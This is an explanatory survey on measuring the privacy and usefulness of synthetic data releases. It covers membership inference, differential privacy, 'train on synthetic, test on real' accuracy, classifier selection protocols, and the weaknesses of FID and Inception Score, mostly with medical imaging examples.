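# Measuring privacy and usefulness together in synthetic data release

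## What does a synthetic data release contain, and what can it give away?

Synthetic data are artificial records produced by a model, called the generator, that has been trained on real ones. An organisation that holds sensitive records and cannot share them with outsiders may publish artificial ones instead, which is called a synthetic data release. Hospitals are the usual example, because health records are useful to researchers and confidential to patients, but banks face the same problem with transactions and statistical agencies with census returns. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) describes a data controller, who holds the source records, and a data user, who wants to analyse them. These may be a hospital and a drug company, or two teams in one firm. Synthetic records appeal to the user because they have the same format as the real ones,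 so the same analysis runs on them unchanged.

Some releases have modest aims. Health Data Insight, a British social enterprise, publishes the Simulacrum, a collection of artificial patients that imitates England's national cancer registry. According to Health Data Insight's *Background* on the project, researchers are meant to use the artificial data to learn the structure of the real data and write their queries, then ask the registry to run those queries on the real data. Health Data Insight warns against drawing clinical conclusions from the Simulacrum alone.

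Other releases aim to replace the real data entirely. Thalhammer, Ogórek and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling*, tried this with lung scans. They trained a model that compresses a CT slice into 512 numbers and can turn such numbers back into an image. They then compressed labelled slices from a separate group of patients, some of whom had a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), and estimated the distribution of the numbers separately for slices with and without a clot. Finally, they drew new sets of numbers from the two distributions, rejected any that fell too close to a real slice, and turned the rest into 38,000 labelled artificial slices.

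When tested on real patients, classifiers trained only on these synthetic slices ranked a slice with a clot above one without it 86.2% of the time, compared with 87.2% for classifiers trained on real slices. The gap was wider on scans from a second source that the generator had not trained on, with 87.2% for synthetic training data and 92.8% for real. A search for copies of real slices found none, but the researchers say their method carries no formal privacy guarantee.

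### Three things to release

The chest CT study follows a sequence that Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of synthetic image generation, use to organise the whole field. Private data train a generator, the generator produces a synthetic set, and the synthetic set trains a classifier. The organisation can publish at any of the last three stages, and its choice fixes what an attacker gets to work with:

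- **The generator.** The attacker can draw as many samples as they like and, with the model's parameters in hand, can also examine how it processes a particular image.
- **The synthetic set.** The attacker has a fixed collection of records and can compare them with a record of interest.
- **The classifier.** The attacker can submit a record and look at the prediction and how confident it is.

In principle, the risk decreases along this sequence. A classifier trained only on the synthetic set cannot hold information about patients that the set lacks, provided its builders did not also use the real records, for instance to tune it. The same is true of the synthetic set relative to the generator. In practice, the risk may not follow this order, because some artefacts are easier to attack than others. Chung and colleagues found that for certain generators trained on chest X-rays, sharing the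 synthetic images was less risky than sharing the classifier.

Three kinds of generator matter for images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other, one producing images and the other trying to tell them from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, then makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Dataset condensation, also known as distillation, does not aim for realistic images. It optimises a very small synthetic set so that a classifier trained on it does about as well as one trained on the full data. The small size does not guarantee privacy. *Classifier-Derived Guidance for Diffusion-Based Medical Dataset Distillation* proposes sharing compact sets instead of scans, but leaves memorised images and membership disclosure as open risks.

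### What an attacker can learn

A real record is a member if it was in the generator's training data, and a non-member otherwise. A membership inference attack uses whatever the organisation released to guess whether a given record is a member. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) set out the problem for machine learning. The attacker in that paper already has the full record, so the harm comes from what membership reveals about the person, which depends on how records get into the dataset. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals that they have the disease.

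A disease registry is the clearest example of how membership alone can be sensitive. Health Data Insight's *Protecting patient confidentiality* explains that the English registry collects data on everyone diagnosed with cancer in England, so learning that someone is in it reveals that they have had a cancer diagnosis. As a precaution, Health Data Insight built the Simulacrum from summaries that each pool at least 50 similar patients. Making the patients artificial would not have been enough on its own, because a membership attack can work even if no released record corresponds to a real person.

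Pooling data also has limits as a privacy protection, as geneticists found early. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed that they could detect one person's DNA in a mixture even when it made up less than 0.1% of the total. The same method worked on published averages. An analyst could compare a person's genome with the frequency of each genetic variant among a study's participants and in a reference group, and test which group it was closer to. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust responded by restricting access to such summaries, as *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies* recounts.

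A fair objection to that response is that the attacker needs the target's genome, and someone who has obtained it has arguably done worse harm already. *Haplotype-based membership inference from summary genomic data* gives this argument alongside the NIH's 2019 decision to let most summary results circulate broadly again, except those from sensitive studies. It then weakens the argument by presenting an attack that does not need the target's genome. The objection has less force for medical images, since a former employer, an insurer or another clinic might legitimately hold a scan without knowing which studies the patient joined.

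A model that links a visible trait to a genetic disease lets anyone draw conclusions about people with that trait, including people whose records were not used to train it. This does not count as a leak here. Shokri and colleagues point out that no useful model can avoid it, because a model's usefulness comes from finding such patterns. They therefore ask what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about anyone else in the population.

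*Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes two stronger attacks. In attribute inference, an attacker who knows part of a training record works out a sensitive field in the rest of it. In reconstruction, the attacker recovers entire training records. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) discusses an example from 2023, in which Carlini and colleagues extracted over a thousand training images from diffusion models. Membership is the mildest of the three disclosures and the most commonly tested, with good reason, since anyone who can rebuild a record from a release can also tell that it was in the training data. A release that hides membership from every possible attacker therefore also prevents reconstruction, but hiding it from one particular attack provides much weaker protection.

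### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns "hides membership from every possible attacker" into mathematics. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one of them contains a certain record and the other does not. A randomised procedure $M$, such as training a generator and sampling from it, satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

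$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

In words, adding or removing one record can barely change the odds of any particular release, so the release is poor evidence about whether the record was there. The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ sets how much the odds may shift, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, usually below one divided by the number of records. In their practical guide *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) call values of $\varepsilon$ under one strong and values under ten reasonable. Leaving $\delta$ aside, an output can be at most about 2.7 times more likely with the record than without it at $\varepsilon = 1$, and about 22,000 times more likely at $\varepsilon = 10$.

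The usual way to train a generator under this constraint is DP-SGD, a variant of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model in many small steps. At each step, it shrinks any record's contribution that exceeds a fixed limit, then adds random noise scaled to that limit. An accounting method combines the privacy loss from all the steps into one final $\varepsilon$.

If the generator satisfies differential privacy, so does every synthetic dataset it produces and every classifier trained only on those datasets. The guarantee still holds whatever anyone does with the output afterwards, a property called post-processing.

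How well the guarantee protects patients depends on what counts as a record and which steps the noise covers. In the chest CT study, the team drew its distributions from 200,000 labelled slices supplied by 871 patients, or about 230 slices each. A guarantee for single slices would protect a patient far less than its $\varepsilon$ suggests. The guarantee also holds only for the steps that the noise protects, which Thalhammer and colleagues give as a reason for not using differentially private training in their own design. The sensitive, labelled slices entered only after the generator had finished training, so noise during training would have protected the patients whose data trained the generator, not the patients in those slices.

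### Two extreme releases

If a hospital published an exact copy of its training set and called it synthetic, the distance between the release and the training data would be zero. A classifier trained on the release would be as accurate as one trained on the real data. An attacker could look up any scan in the release and tell, without error, whether it was in the training set. Removing the names would not protect the patients. *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis* notes that features such as the face in a brain MRI can identify a person from the pixels alone.

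If the hospital published random noise, no attack could do better than guessing, because the noise would not depend on the patients' records. But no one could learn anything about medicine from it either.

Under differential privacy, the noise has the strongest possible guarantee and the copy has none. For the noise, the probability of any output is the same with or without a given patient, so $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero. For the copy, the probability of publishing exactly $D$ is one when the data are $D$ and zero when they are $D'$. The inequality becomes $1 \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot 0 + \delta$, which requires $\delta = 1$ whatever the value of $\varepsilon$, and that gives no protection. The copy would still get a perfect score in an evaluation that measured only quality, and the noise would get one in an evaluation that measured only resistance to attacks.

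In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on knee and brain MRI, heart CT and chest X-rays. On average, the models memorised 37.2% of the training images, and 68.7% of the synthetic images were copies. The team counted two images as a match if they were more alike, in the feature space of a copy-detection network, than 95% of training images are to their nearest neighbour in a separate set of real images. Some matches in the knee data shared the overall structure but not the fine detail, so "copies" is a somewhat generous word, but chance alone would put the memorised share near 5%.

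Radiologists who graded the images without knowing which model had made them generally rated one of these diffusion models above the other generators. A GAN that the team trained on the three-dimensional scans failed to produce realistic images, and most of its supposed copies shared little with the originals. On the X-rays, a different GAN came close to the diffusion model in the radiologists' grades and produced almost no copies, so better image quality does not necessarily require more copying.

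The amount of training data also affects whether a model copies its training images. In *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (2026), diffusion models trained on small sets of low-resolution medical images reproduced those images, and began to generate new ones at around 5,000 training images. That threshold does not hold for every model. The X-ray model of Dar and colleagues memorised about a third of 10,000 images.

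There is a hard limit on how private and useful a release can be at the same time. Kulynych and colleagues trace it to a 2003 result by Dinur and Nissim: if a dataset describes $n$ people, an attacker who gets accurate enough answers to a number of simple questions proportional to $n$ can reconstruct the secrets of most of them. This holds whether the answers come from a query system or from a table of artificial people. A release that guaranteed accurate answers to every question would therefore expose the people in the original data. Differential privacy lets a publisher choose a trade-off between privacy and accuracy within this limit, but does not remove it. The US Census Bureau made this choice explicitly for the 2020 census. It published differentially private data that keep selected statistics accurate, such as the population counts used to draw electoral districts, and did not guarantee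 the accuracy of the rest.

*Copula-Based Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) separates three properties of good synthetic data. Fidelity is how closely the synthetic data resemble the real data statistically. Utility is how well they perform in a task, such as training a classifier that will be used on real cases. Privacy is how little they disclose about the people in the original data.

Researchers often merge the first two. Chung and colleagues, for example, list data fidelity and classification accuracy together under utility, whereas Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) score them separately in *DPImageBench*, a benchmark of differentially private image generators. The chest CT study shows why separate scores are useful. Thalhammer and colleagues measured fidelity with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the feature statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are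 more alike. Their synthetic slices scored 0.055 against the real ones, about six times the 0.009 between two real collections, yet classifiers trained on the synthetic slices lost only one percentage point.

Conversely, Ponomareva and colleagues warn that images with a good FID may train a poor classifier. Thalhammer and colleagues found that their model did not consistently reproduce clots, which are small and show up only in a narrow band of CT intensities. A synthetic slice that is missing its clot still looks like a chest, but it goes into the classifier's training set with the wrong label.

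## How is usefulness measured by training a classifier?

A synthetic slice that has lost its clot does its damage when someone trains a classifier on it, so the most common test of usefulness is to train one and see how it does on real patients. Researchers call this "train on synthetic, test on real", and the resulting score is the release's downstream accuracy. The steps are:

1. Split the real records into a training part and a test part, keeping each patient's records together.
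2. Train the generator on the training part only, and draw a labelled synthetic set from it.
3. Train a classifier on the synthetic set.
4. Count how often that classifier is right on the real test part.
5. Train the same classifier on the real training part and test it on the same records. This gives the ceiling.
6. Work out what a classifier that had learned nothing would score. This gives the floor.

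The test records have to be real because a classifier can do very well on synthetic records by learning quirks that only synthetic records have. They also have to be kept out of the generator's training data. Otherwise, the generator could copy a test patient's scan, and the classifier would be tested on an image it had trained on.

The score from training on real data is only an approximate upper limit. Chung and colleagues trained classifiers on skin-lesion images from a fine-tuned diffusion model, and the best reached 74.6%, compared with 73.4% for real images. That difference is about the size of the variation between their runs, but a real gain is possible because a generator pretrained on public images can add information that the private training set lacks.

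The accuracy a classifier can reach without learning anything depends on how common each class is. With ten equally common classes, guessing scores 10%. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, about 61% of the test faces are labeled "female", so a classifier that always answers "female" scores about 61%. In the benchmark by Gong and colleagues, a classifier trained on images from one differentially private GAN at ε = 1 scored 61.4% on this task. It had learned next to nothing, although 61.4% looks like modest success on its own.

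### What else moves the score

The choice of classifier matters because a weak one limits accuracy even on real data. The original paper on DP-MERF, a private generator, reported a best accuracy of 87.9% on the real images of FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, but Gong and colleagues point out that a standard network reaches 94.4%. Synthetic data can look closer to real data under the weaker classifier, because that classifier never used the detail that the synthetic images are missing. The benchmark therefore trains three strong image networks. Chung and colleagues used a network already trained on a large public photo collection, which improves accuracy with any training data, good or bad, so their accuracies are not comparable with those of a classifier trained from scratch.

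The number of synthetic records also matters. A larger sample represents the generator's output more reliably, but it cannot supply information the generator did not learn. Gong and colleagues drew 60,000 images for every dataset, almost three times the 21,000 real training images in EuroSAT (satellite photographs) and less than a quarter of the 269,538 in Camelyon (lymph node tissue images).

Chung and colleagues used a condensation method on CelebA to vary the size of the synthetic set. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of true cases it finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, was 0.858 when the synthetic set was half the size of the real one. It rose to 0.882 at 60% and was 0.879 at 90%, while a membership attack on the images kept getting stronger. If the generator is differentially private, drawing more samples from it causes no further privacy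 loss, by the post-processing property.

The difficulty of the task can outweigh every other influence on accuracy. For their main comparison, Gong and colleagues shrank all larger images to 32 × 32 pixels. When they repeated the CelebA test at 128 × 128 pixels with ε = 10, average accuracy across the generators fell from 84.0% to 65.6%. PrivImage, one of the strongest generators at the smaller size, fell from 92.0% to 61.2%, which is the floor. They kept the generators small and think larger ones might do better, but a hospital with full-size scans should not expect the accuracy reported at 32 pixels.

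### Choosing the final classifier

A classifier learns in epochs, which are full passes through its training set, and researchers usually save a copy after each one. Early copies have learned too little, while late ones may have learned the peculiarities of the synthetic images and become worse at classifying real ones. Gong and colleagues describe four ways to choose which copy to keep.

The evaluator can decide in advance to stop training the classifier after a fixed number of epochs, say 50, and then test it. This choice uses no sensitive data, so it respects differential privacy. But the right stopping point varies from dataset to dataset, and a badly chosen one makes the synthetic data look less useful than they are.

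If the evaluator tests every saved copy of the classifier on the sensitive test set, which contains real records, and reports the best score, that score is biased upwards. On 10,000 test images, a classifier with a true accuracy of 75% will typically score about 0.4 points above or below that by chance, and the best of many scores will tend to be one that is too high. Choosing a classifier this way also breaks differential privacy, because the choice depends on real people's records with no noise added.

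The evaluator can set some synthetic images aside and keep the copy of the classifier that does best on them. This respects differential privacy and doesn't use the test set, but a copy can score well on synthetic images because it has learned their artefacts. The effect was large for DP-Kernel, a generator that adds noise to its training loss. On EuroSAT at ε = 1, its images gave 48.2% accuracy when the evaluator picked the classifier using the test set and 27.0% when the evaluator used synthetic images.

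Gong and colleagues propose that the evaluator set aside a third group of real records, the validation set, and add noise to each copy's score on it before picking the copy with the best score. This method allows tuning, avoids the upward bias and satisfies differential privacy.

The evaluator adds noise using a standard technique called "report noisy max". It adds a random draw from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$ to each copy's count of correct answers, and reveals only which copy has the highest noisy count. Adding or removing one validation image changes any copy's count by at most one, so a small amount of noise is enough to mask the effect of any single image.

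Suppose there are 5,000 validation images, and three saved copies of the classifier label 3,900, 3,904 and 3,700 of them correctly. At ε = 1, the noise added to these counts might be +1.3, −0.8 and +0.4, giving 3,901.3, 3,903.2 and 3,700.4. The second copy still has the highest count. The noise would put the first copy ahead of the second about 3% of the time at ε = 1, and about 31% of the time at ε = 0.2, where the noise is five times larger. Choosing the first copy instead of the second would lower accuracy by four images in 5,000, or 0.08 percentage points.

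This step does not add to the privacy budget if the validation images are separate from the ones that trained the generator. Each image is then used in only one of the two noisy steps, so the total ε is the larger of the two steps' ε values.

Some gaps in privacy remain. The noise protects the choice of classifier, but the evaluator then publishes the test accuracy without noise. Like earlier work, Gong and colleagues ignore the privacy loss from tuning the generator's settings, though they limit the problem by using each method's default settings. The guarantee also covers single images, not patients, as Gong (2026) acknowledges in the dissertation *Towards High Quality DP Image Synthesis*. A patient with 200 validation images could shift a count by 200, which noise of about one image would not hide.

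### How much the choice inflates the results

Of the twelve methods that Gong and colleagues reviewed, five tuned their classifiers on the sensitive test set, three used a fixed epoch, two used synthetic images, and two released no code. Three of the five that tuned on the test set (PE, PrivImage and DP-FETA) share authors with the benchmark, so the benchmark partly corrects their own earlier practice.

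Gong and colleagues reran the methods under the different protocols and compared the accuracy with that from tuning on the test set. At ε = 1, averaged over seven datasets, accuracy was 4.48 percentage points lower with synthetic validation and 1.33 points lower with noisy real validation. At ε = 10, the drops were 3.00 and 1.12 points. The noise has little effect in the example above, so most of the drop with noisy real validation probably comes from no longer tuning on the test set.

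Individual results vary more than the averages. With DP-LoRA, accuracy on handwritten digits at ε = 1 rose from 76.6% with test-set tuning to 82.2% with noisy validation. Within one training run, the test-tuned score is by definition the best that any saved copy achieved, so the two figures must come from separate runs, and part of any single difference is chance.

The choice of tuning protocol hardly changes the ranking of methods. The same method comes first under test-set tuning and noisy validation in 13 of the 14 combinations of dataset and budget. But a comparison is misleading when a paper sets its own test-tuned score against a rival's score from a stricter protocol, because the inflation can be comparable to the gain that a new method reports. *RPGen* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports accuracy 5.45% higher on average than earlier methods on CelebA and CIFAR-10,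 a set of small photographs of objects. Switching from test-set tuning to synthetic validation lowers the score by 4.48 points at ε = 1 with the same generator.

Gong and colleagues prefer noisy validation on real data to validation on synthetic data, because synthetic validation underestimates how useful the synthetic data could be. That is right if the hospital trains the classifier itself. But a drug company that receives only the synthetic records has to choose its classifier using synthetic images, so the lower figure from synthetic validation is a better estimate of how well its classifier would perform.

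### How close private synthetic images come to real ones

The table gives the best accuracy on each dataset in the benchmark, under noisy real validation. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and task | Floor | Best at ε = 1 | Best at ε = 10 | Trained on real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | about 10 | 95.6 (DP-FETA) | 98.1 (DP-FETA) | 99.7 |
| FashionMNIST, clothes | 10 | 81.7 (DP-FETA) | 87.3 (DP-FETA) | 94.5 |
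| CIFAR-10, objects in 10 classes | 10 | 74.5 (PrivImage) | 78.4 (PrivImage) | 93.1 |
| CIFAR-100, objects in 100 classes | 1 | 15.4 (PE) | 33.2 (DP-LoRA) | 74.6 |
| EuroSAT, land use from satellites | about 10 | 70.7 (DP-LoRA) | 83.6 (DP-LoRA) | 97.5 |
| CelebA, gender | about 61 | 90.8 (PrivImage) | 94.2 (DP-FETA) | 97.7 |
| Camelyon, cancer in lymph nodes | about 50 | 85.2 (PDP-Diffusion) | 87.0 (DP-LoRA) | 87.7 |

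PE uses an existing image model. Each private image votes for the outputs most like it, and PE adds noise to the vote counts. The other four methods train diffusion models with DP-SGD. DP-FETA pretrains its model on noisy averages of the private images, while PDP-Diffusion, PrivImage and DP-LoRA pretrain on public images. PrivImage selects the public images that best match the private ones, and DP-LoRA trains only a small set of added parameters after pretraining.

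The gap on the medical dataset is less than one point at ε = 10. With 100 classes, even the best synthetic data at ε = 1 lose most of the usable signal. The same number of training images is spread over ten times as many classes as in CIFAR-10, so each class has fewer images and is harder to distinguish from the noise.

Some rows look different when accuracy is compared with both the floor and the ceiling. On digits at ε = 1, a classifier trained on synthetic data gets about 95% of the way from floor to ceiling. On CelebA, raw accuracy is almost as high, at 90.8%, but the classifier gets only about 81% of the way.

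These figures are also slightly optimistic, because picking the best of 13 results (DP-LDM appears in two versions) by test accuracy is a mild form of the tuning that the benchmark warns against. An organisation has to commit to one generator, and the wrong choice can lower accuracy substantially. PrivImage leads on CIFAR-10 at both budgets, but on EuroSAT at ε = 1 it scores 47.3%, against 70.7% for DP-LoRA. For tabular data, *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis Algorithms* also found no method that consistently beat the rest.

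### What one accuracy figure leaves out

Overall accuracy counts every test record equally, so a rare class has little effect on it. The skin-lesion set that Chung and colleagues used has 375 images of basal cell carcinoma, 357 of squamous cell carcinoma and 192 of melanoma, the most dangerous of the three. On a test set with this mix, a classifier that got every carcinoma right and missed every melanoma would score 79%. That is higher than the 73.4% that Chung and colleagues got from real images, even though the classifier would be unfit for clinical use. Reporting the share of each class that the classifier finds would reveal the missed melanomas.

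The score also covers only the task that the evaluator chose. CelebA labels each face with 40 attributes, but Gong and colleagues test only gender, which is also the label they gave the generators. Someone studying another attribute with the same synthetic faces would learn little from the 94.2% score. No release can be accurate for every question and still protect the people in it, so good results on the chosen task are weak evidence about other tasks.

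Earlier work had found that differential privacy can reduce accuracy more for small groups of people than for large ones. A small group contributes few examples to each step of DP-SGD, so the noise can hide patterns specific to that group. Chung and colleagues checked this on the skin-lesion images by comparing two skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale: type 2, a lighter type and the majority in the data, and type 6, the darkest type and a minority.

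A classifier trained on real images without privacy protection scored 71.2% on lighter skin and 75.7% on darker skin. Training on real images with DP-SGD lowered these scores by 6.9 and 9.0 points on average, while training on synthetic images lowered them by 4.9 and 2.1 points. The darker-skinned minority therefore lost more accuracy than the majority with DP-SGD but less with synthetic images. Overall accuracy would show almost none of this difference, because if 5% of patients had the darkest skin type, a nine-point fall among them would lower the total by less than half a point.

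The result is encouraging for synthetic data, but the whole set has only 924 images, so the darker-skin figures depend on a small number of patients. The two synthetic methods that Chung and colleagues single out for their accuracy on darker skin are not differentially private, whereas every DP-SGD classifier in the comparison had a finite ε. Some of the synthetic methods' advantage may come from weaker privacy protection.

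## What do FID and Inception Score measure, and what do they miss?

Unlike downstream accuracy, the two best-known image scores, the Inception Score (IS) and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), don't require a task, labels or a newly trained classifier. Both pass images through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort 1.2 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes of objects, animals and scenes. IS uses the network's class predictions, while FID uses the features the network computes just before them.

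### The Inception Score

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, introduced IS as a substitute for human judges. They had found that paid annotators' verdicts depended on how the task was set up, and that annotators became much harsher once they got feedback on their mistakes. The automatic score rewards images that the network labels confidently and collections that spread over many classes:

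$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{\bar{p}(c)}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of synthetic images, the outer sum runs over the images $x$, and the inner sum runs over the classes $c$. The network gives image $x$ the probability $p(c \mid x)$ of belonging to class $c$, and $\bar{p}(c)$ is the average of $p(c \mid x)$ over all synthetic images. The inner sum is large when the prediction for an image differs sharply from the average prediction.

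If a ten-class classifier is certain about every synthetic image and the images are spread evenly over the classes, each image has probability 1 for its own class and the average probability of each class is 0.1. The inner sum is then $\log(1/0.1) = \log 10$, and the score is $\exp(\log 10) = 10$. This is the maximum, since IS cannot exceed the number of classes. If the classifier instead gives each image's class a probability of 90% and splits the rest evenly among the other classes, the score drops to 5.8. If it is certain but the images are spread evenly over only five classes, the score is 5. The score is 1 if the classifier is certain that every image belongs to the same class, or if it gives all ten classes equal probability for every image.

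Salimans and colleagues found that the Inception Score agreed well with human annotators. They advised computing it on about 50,000 images because it partly measures variety.

### The Fréchet Inception Distance

The IS formula contains no real images. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proposed FID to fix this. They ran real and synthetic images through Inception and kept the 2,048 numbers that its last pooling layer produces for each image. They then summarised each collection by its mean and covariance, and computed the distance between the two normal distributions with those means and covariances:

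$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2\,(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

The vector $m$ and the matrix $C$ are the mean and covariance of the synthetic features, and $m_w$ and $C_w$ are those of the real ones. A covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the power ½ is a matrix square root.

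Suppose a single feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the real images, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2 in the synthetic images. The first term of the formula is $0.5^2 = 0.25$. The variances are 1 and 1.44, so the second term is $1 + 1.44 - 2\sqrt{1 \times 1.44} = 0.04$, and the total is 0.29. A synthetic standard deviation of 0.8 would give the same second term, so you can't tell from the total whether the synthetic images vary too much or too little.

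Heusel and colleagues tested both scores by damaging celebrity photographs by increasing amounts. They added noise, blurred them, covered parts with black rectangles, twisted them into swirls, and mixed in unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the damage. IS fluctuated, stayed flat or even improved, which is a large part of why FID replaced it as the standard score.

### Copies and the choice of reference images

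Neither formula compares a synthetic image with any single real one. If a hospital released an exact copy of its training scans, the FID against those scans would be 0, the best possible value, because the means and covariances would match, and the IS would equal that of the real scans. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) pointed out in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* that neither score detects a memorised training set, and Gong and colleagues give this as a reason for adding other measures to their benchmark.

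FID can even reward copying when the training images serve as the reference, which has been the usual practice since Heusel and colleagues. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ImageNet's validation images, which are real photographs outside the training set, score 1.68 against the training images. Many recent generators score better, at around 1.5 or lower, although people can still tell their pictures from real ones.

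When FID is measured against the training set, a copy of that set scores 0, which is better than the 1.68 scored by new real photographs. If the evaluator uses held-out photographs as the reference instead, the copy scores 1.68, because the distance is the same in both directions. An equally large set of new photographs would score about the same, so copying no longer improves the score, but FID still doesn't detect it.

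An FID below that of real photographs does not prove copying either. Yang and colleagues reduced a generator's FID to 0.72 by training it directly to lower that score. That stage of training used only the means and covariances of the real features, with no real images. The generator learned to match the reference statistics more closely than a fresh sample of photographs does.

Choosing reference images takes extra care with medical scans, because neighbouring slices from one patient are nearly identical. In *M3-Score*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026) build their reference sets by taking one slice from every patient before taking a second from anyone, and when they compare two real sets, they draw them from different patients. Whichever reference the evaluator picks, the generator's differential privacy guarantee does not cover an FID published without noise, just as it does not cover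 an unprotected test accuracy.

### Small samples make FID too high

Two samples from the same source never have the same mean, and FID squares the difference, so chance differences always raise the score. For one feature with standard deviation 1 and two samples of 50 images, the squared difference between the means averages 0.04, as large as the spread term in the example above. FID adds up such errors over 2,048 features and the roughly two million distinct entries of their covariance matrix. Yang and colleagues note that estimating this matrix reliably takes far more than 2,048 images.

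FID depends strongly on the number of images at the dataset sizes hospitals work with. In *Multimodal Taxonomic Conditioning for Generative Plankton Imagery* (2026), the FID between two separate sets of 3,000 real plankton images was 10.98, where a perfect score is 0. Nishankar and colleagues found that FID on brain MRI fell from 169.5 with 25 images to 67.3 with 500, while the kernel-based distance they propose changed by about 5% over the same range.

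Chung and colleagues left FID out of their comparison for this reason. Their skin-lesion set has 924 images, and they used 2,000 each from CelebA and from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) is a common alternative that compares the two collections' Inception features without upward bias, though its results are still noisy on small sets.

### What the formula leaves out of the features

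FID uses only means and covariances, so two quite different collections can receive the same score, as *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) explains. *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) partly defends FID on the grounds that its formula is exact for a wider family than the normal distributions, so non-normal features do not discredit it. But every distribution in that family is symmetric about its centre. Inception features cannot fall below zero and are often close to it, so they probably don't belong to the family.

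This gap is also open to exploitation. *MIND* (2026) shows that someone can lower a collection's FID without visibly changing the images.

### Features learned from photographs

Inception Score (IS) uses a classifier trained on ImageNet, which has no class for a chest X-ray with a small clot or for an early melanoma. If the classifier labels all chest X-rays alike, a perfect set of them scores near 1, the minimum. Gong and colleagues accept IS only for natural images. Even on photographs, a set that repeated one flawless picture of each class would get the maximum score.

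The case against FID on medical images is strong but less clear-cut. Nishankar and colleagues trained a diffusion model on brain MRI and scored each image by its distance from the centre of the real images in feature space. With Inception features, a generated scan landed farther from the centre than a real one 55.5% of the time, barely above chance. With features from RadioDINO, a network trained on CT, MRI and ultrasound images, it did so 81.9% of the time. When they altered tumours and equal areas of healthy tissue, their RadioDINO distance was 1.4 to 1.8 times as sensitive to the tumour changes, while an Inception-based distance was about equally sensitive to both, with a ratio of 1.05. An Inception-based score could easily miss a generator's errors in tumours.

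Other studies, in which experts judged the images, support ImageNet features. Woodland and colleagues, as summarised by Nishankar and colleagues, tested sixteen generators on four types of medical image. Rankings based on ImageNet features were closer to the experts' rankings than those based on features trained on the radiology collection that RadioDINO later used. In *HistoFID* (2026), two pathologists ordered altered versions of tissue images by similarity to a reference, and the Inception distance gave almost the same order (rank correlation 0.95). Those alterations, such as heavier compression, changed the whole image. Noticing that an image has degraded is much easier than noticing that a lesion is anatomically wrong, so these findings are compatible with the earlier ones.

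### When FID and classifier accuracy disagree

Ravuri and Vinyals tested both scores on ImageNet, where the scores should work best. They replaced every training image with a synthetic one of the same class and measured downstream accuracy. The generators included BigGAN-deep, then one of the best GANs; HAM, which generates an image piece by piece; and VQ-VAE-2, which compresses images into codes and learns to produce new codes.

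| Training images | Size in pixels | Accuracy on real images | IS (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 128 × 128 | 68.8% | 165.4 | 1.6 |
| BigGAN-deep | 128 × 128 | 40.6% | 71.3 | 4.2 |
| HAM | 128 × 128 | 54.1% | 17.0 | 46.1 |
| Real | 256 × 256 | 73.1% | 331.8 | 2.5 |
| BigGAN-deep | 256 × 256 | 42.7% | 109.4 | 11.8 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 256 × 256 | 54.8% | 43.4 | 38.1 |

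At the smaller size, BigGAN-deep's FID was about eleven times better than HAM's, yet a classifier trained on its images was 13 points less accurate. Choosing a generator by FID or IS would have meant choosing the wrong one for training classifiers. Per-class accuracy also showed that BigGAN-deep had failed to learn particular classes, which neither score had revealed. Earlier work on smaller GANs had found that accuracy improved along with both scores, so the disagreement may be worst between different kinds of generators.

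Later results suggest that it can also arise within one kind of model. Wu and colleagues used a training set of retinal photographs, in which 78,537 showed no sign of glaucoma requiring referral and only 2,616 did. They trained a GAN on the glaucoma images and saved ten versions of it as its FID improved from 176 to 17. With each version, they generated enough glaucoma images to balance the classes, then trained classifiers on the real and synthetic images together.

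Versions with better FIDs tended to produce worse classifiers, with a rank correlation of 0.69 that would rarely arise by chance. For two diffusion models, the relationship was weak and not statistically significant. The diffusion evidence is limited because each model had only seven variants, and three of the retinal-photograph variants had almost identical FIDs.

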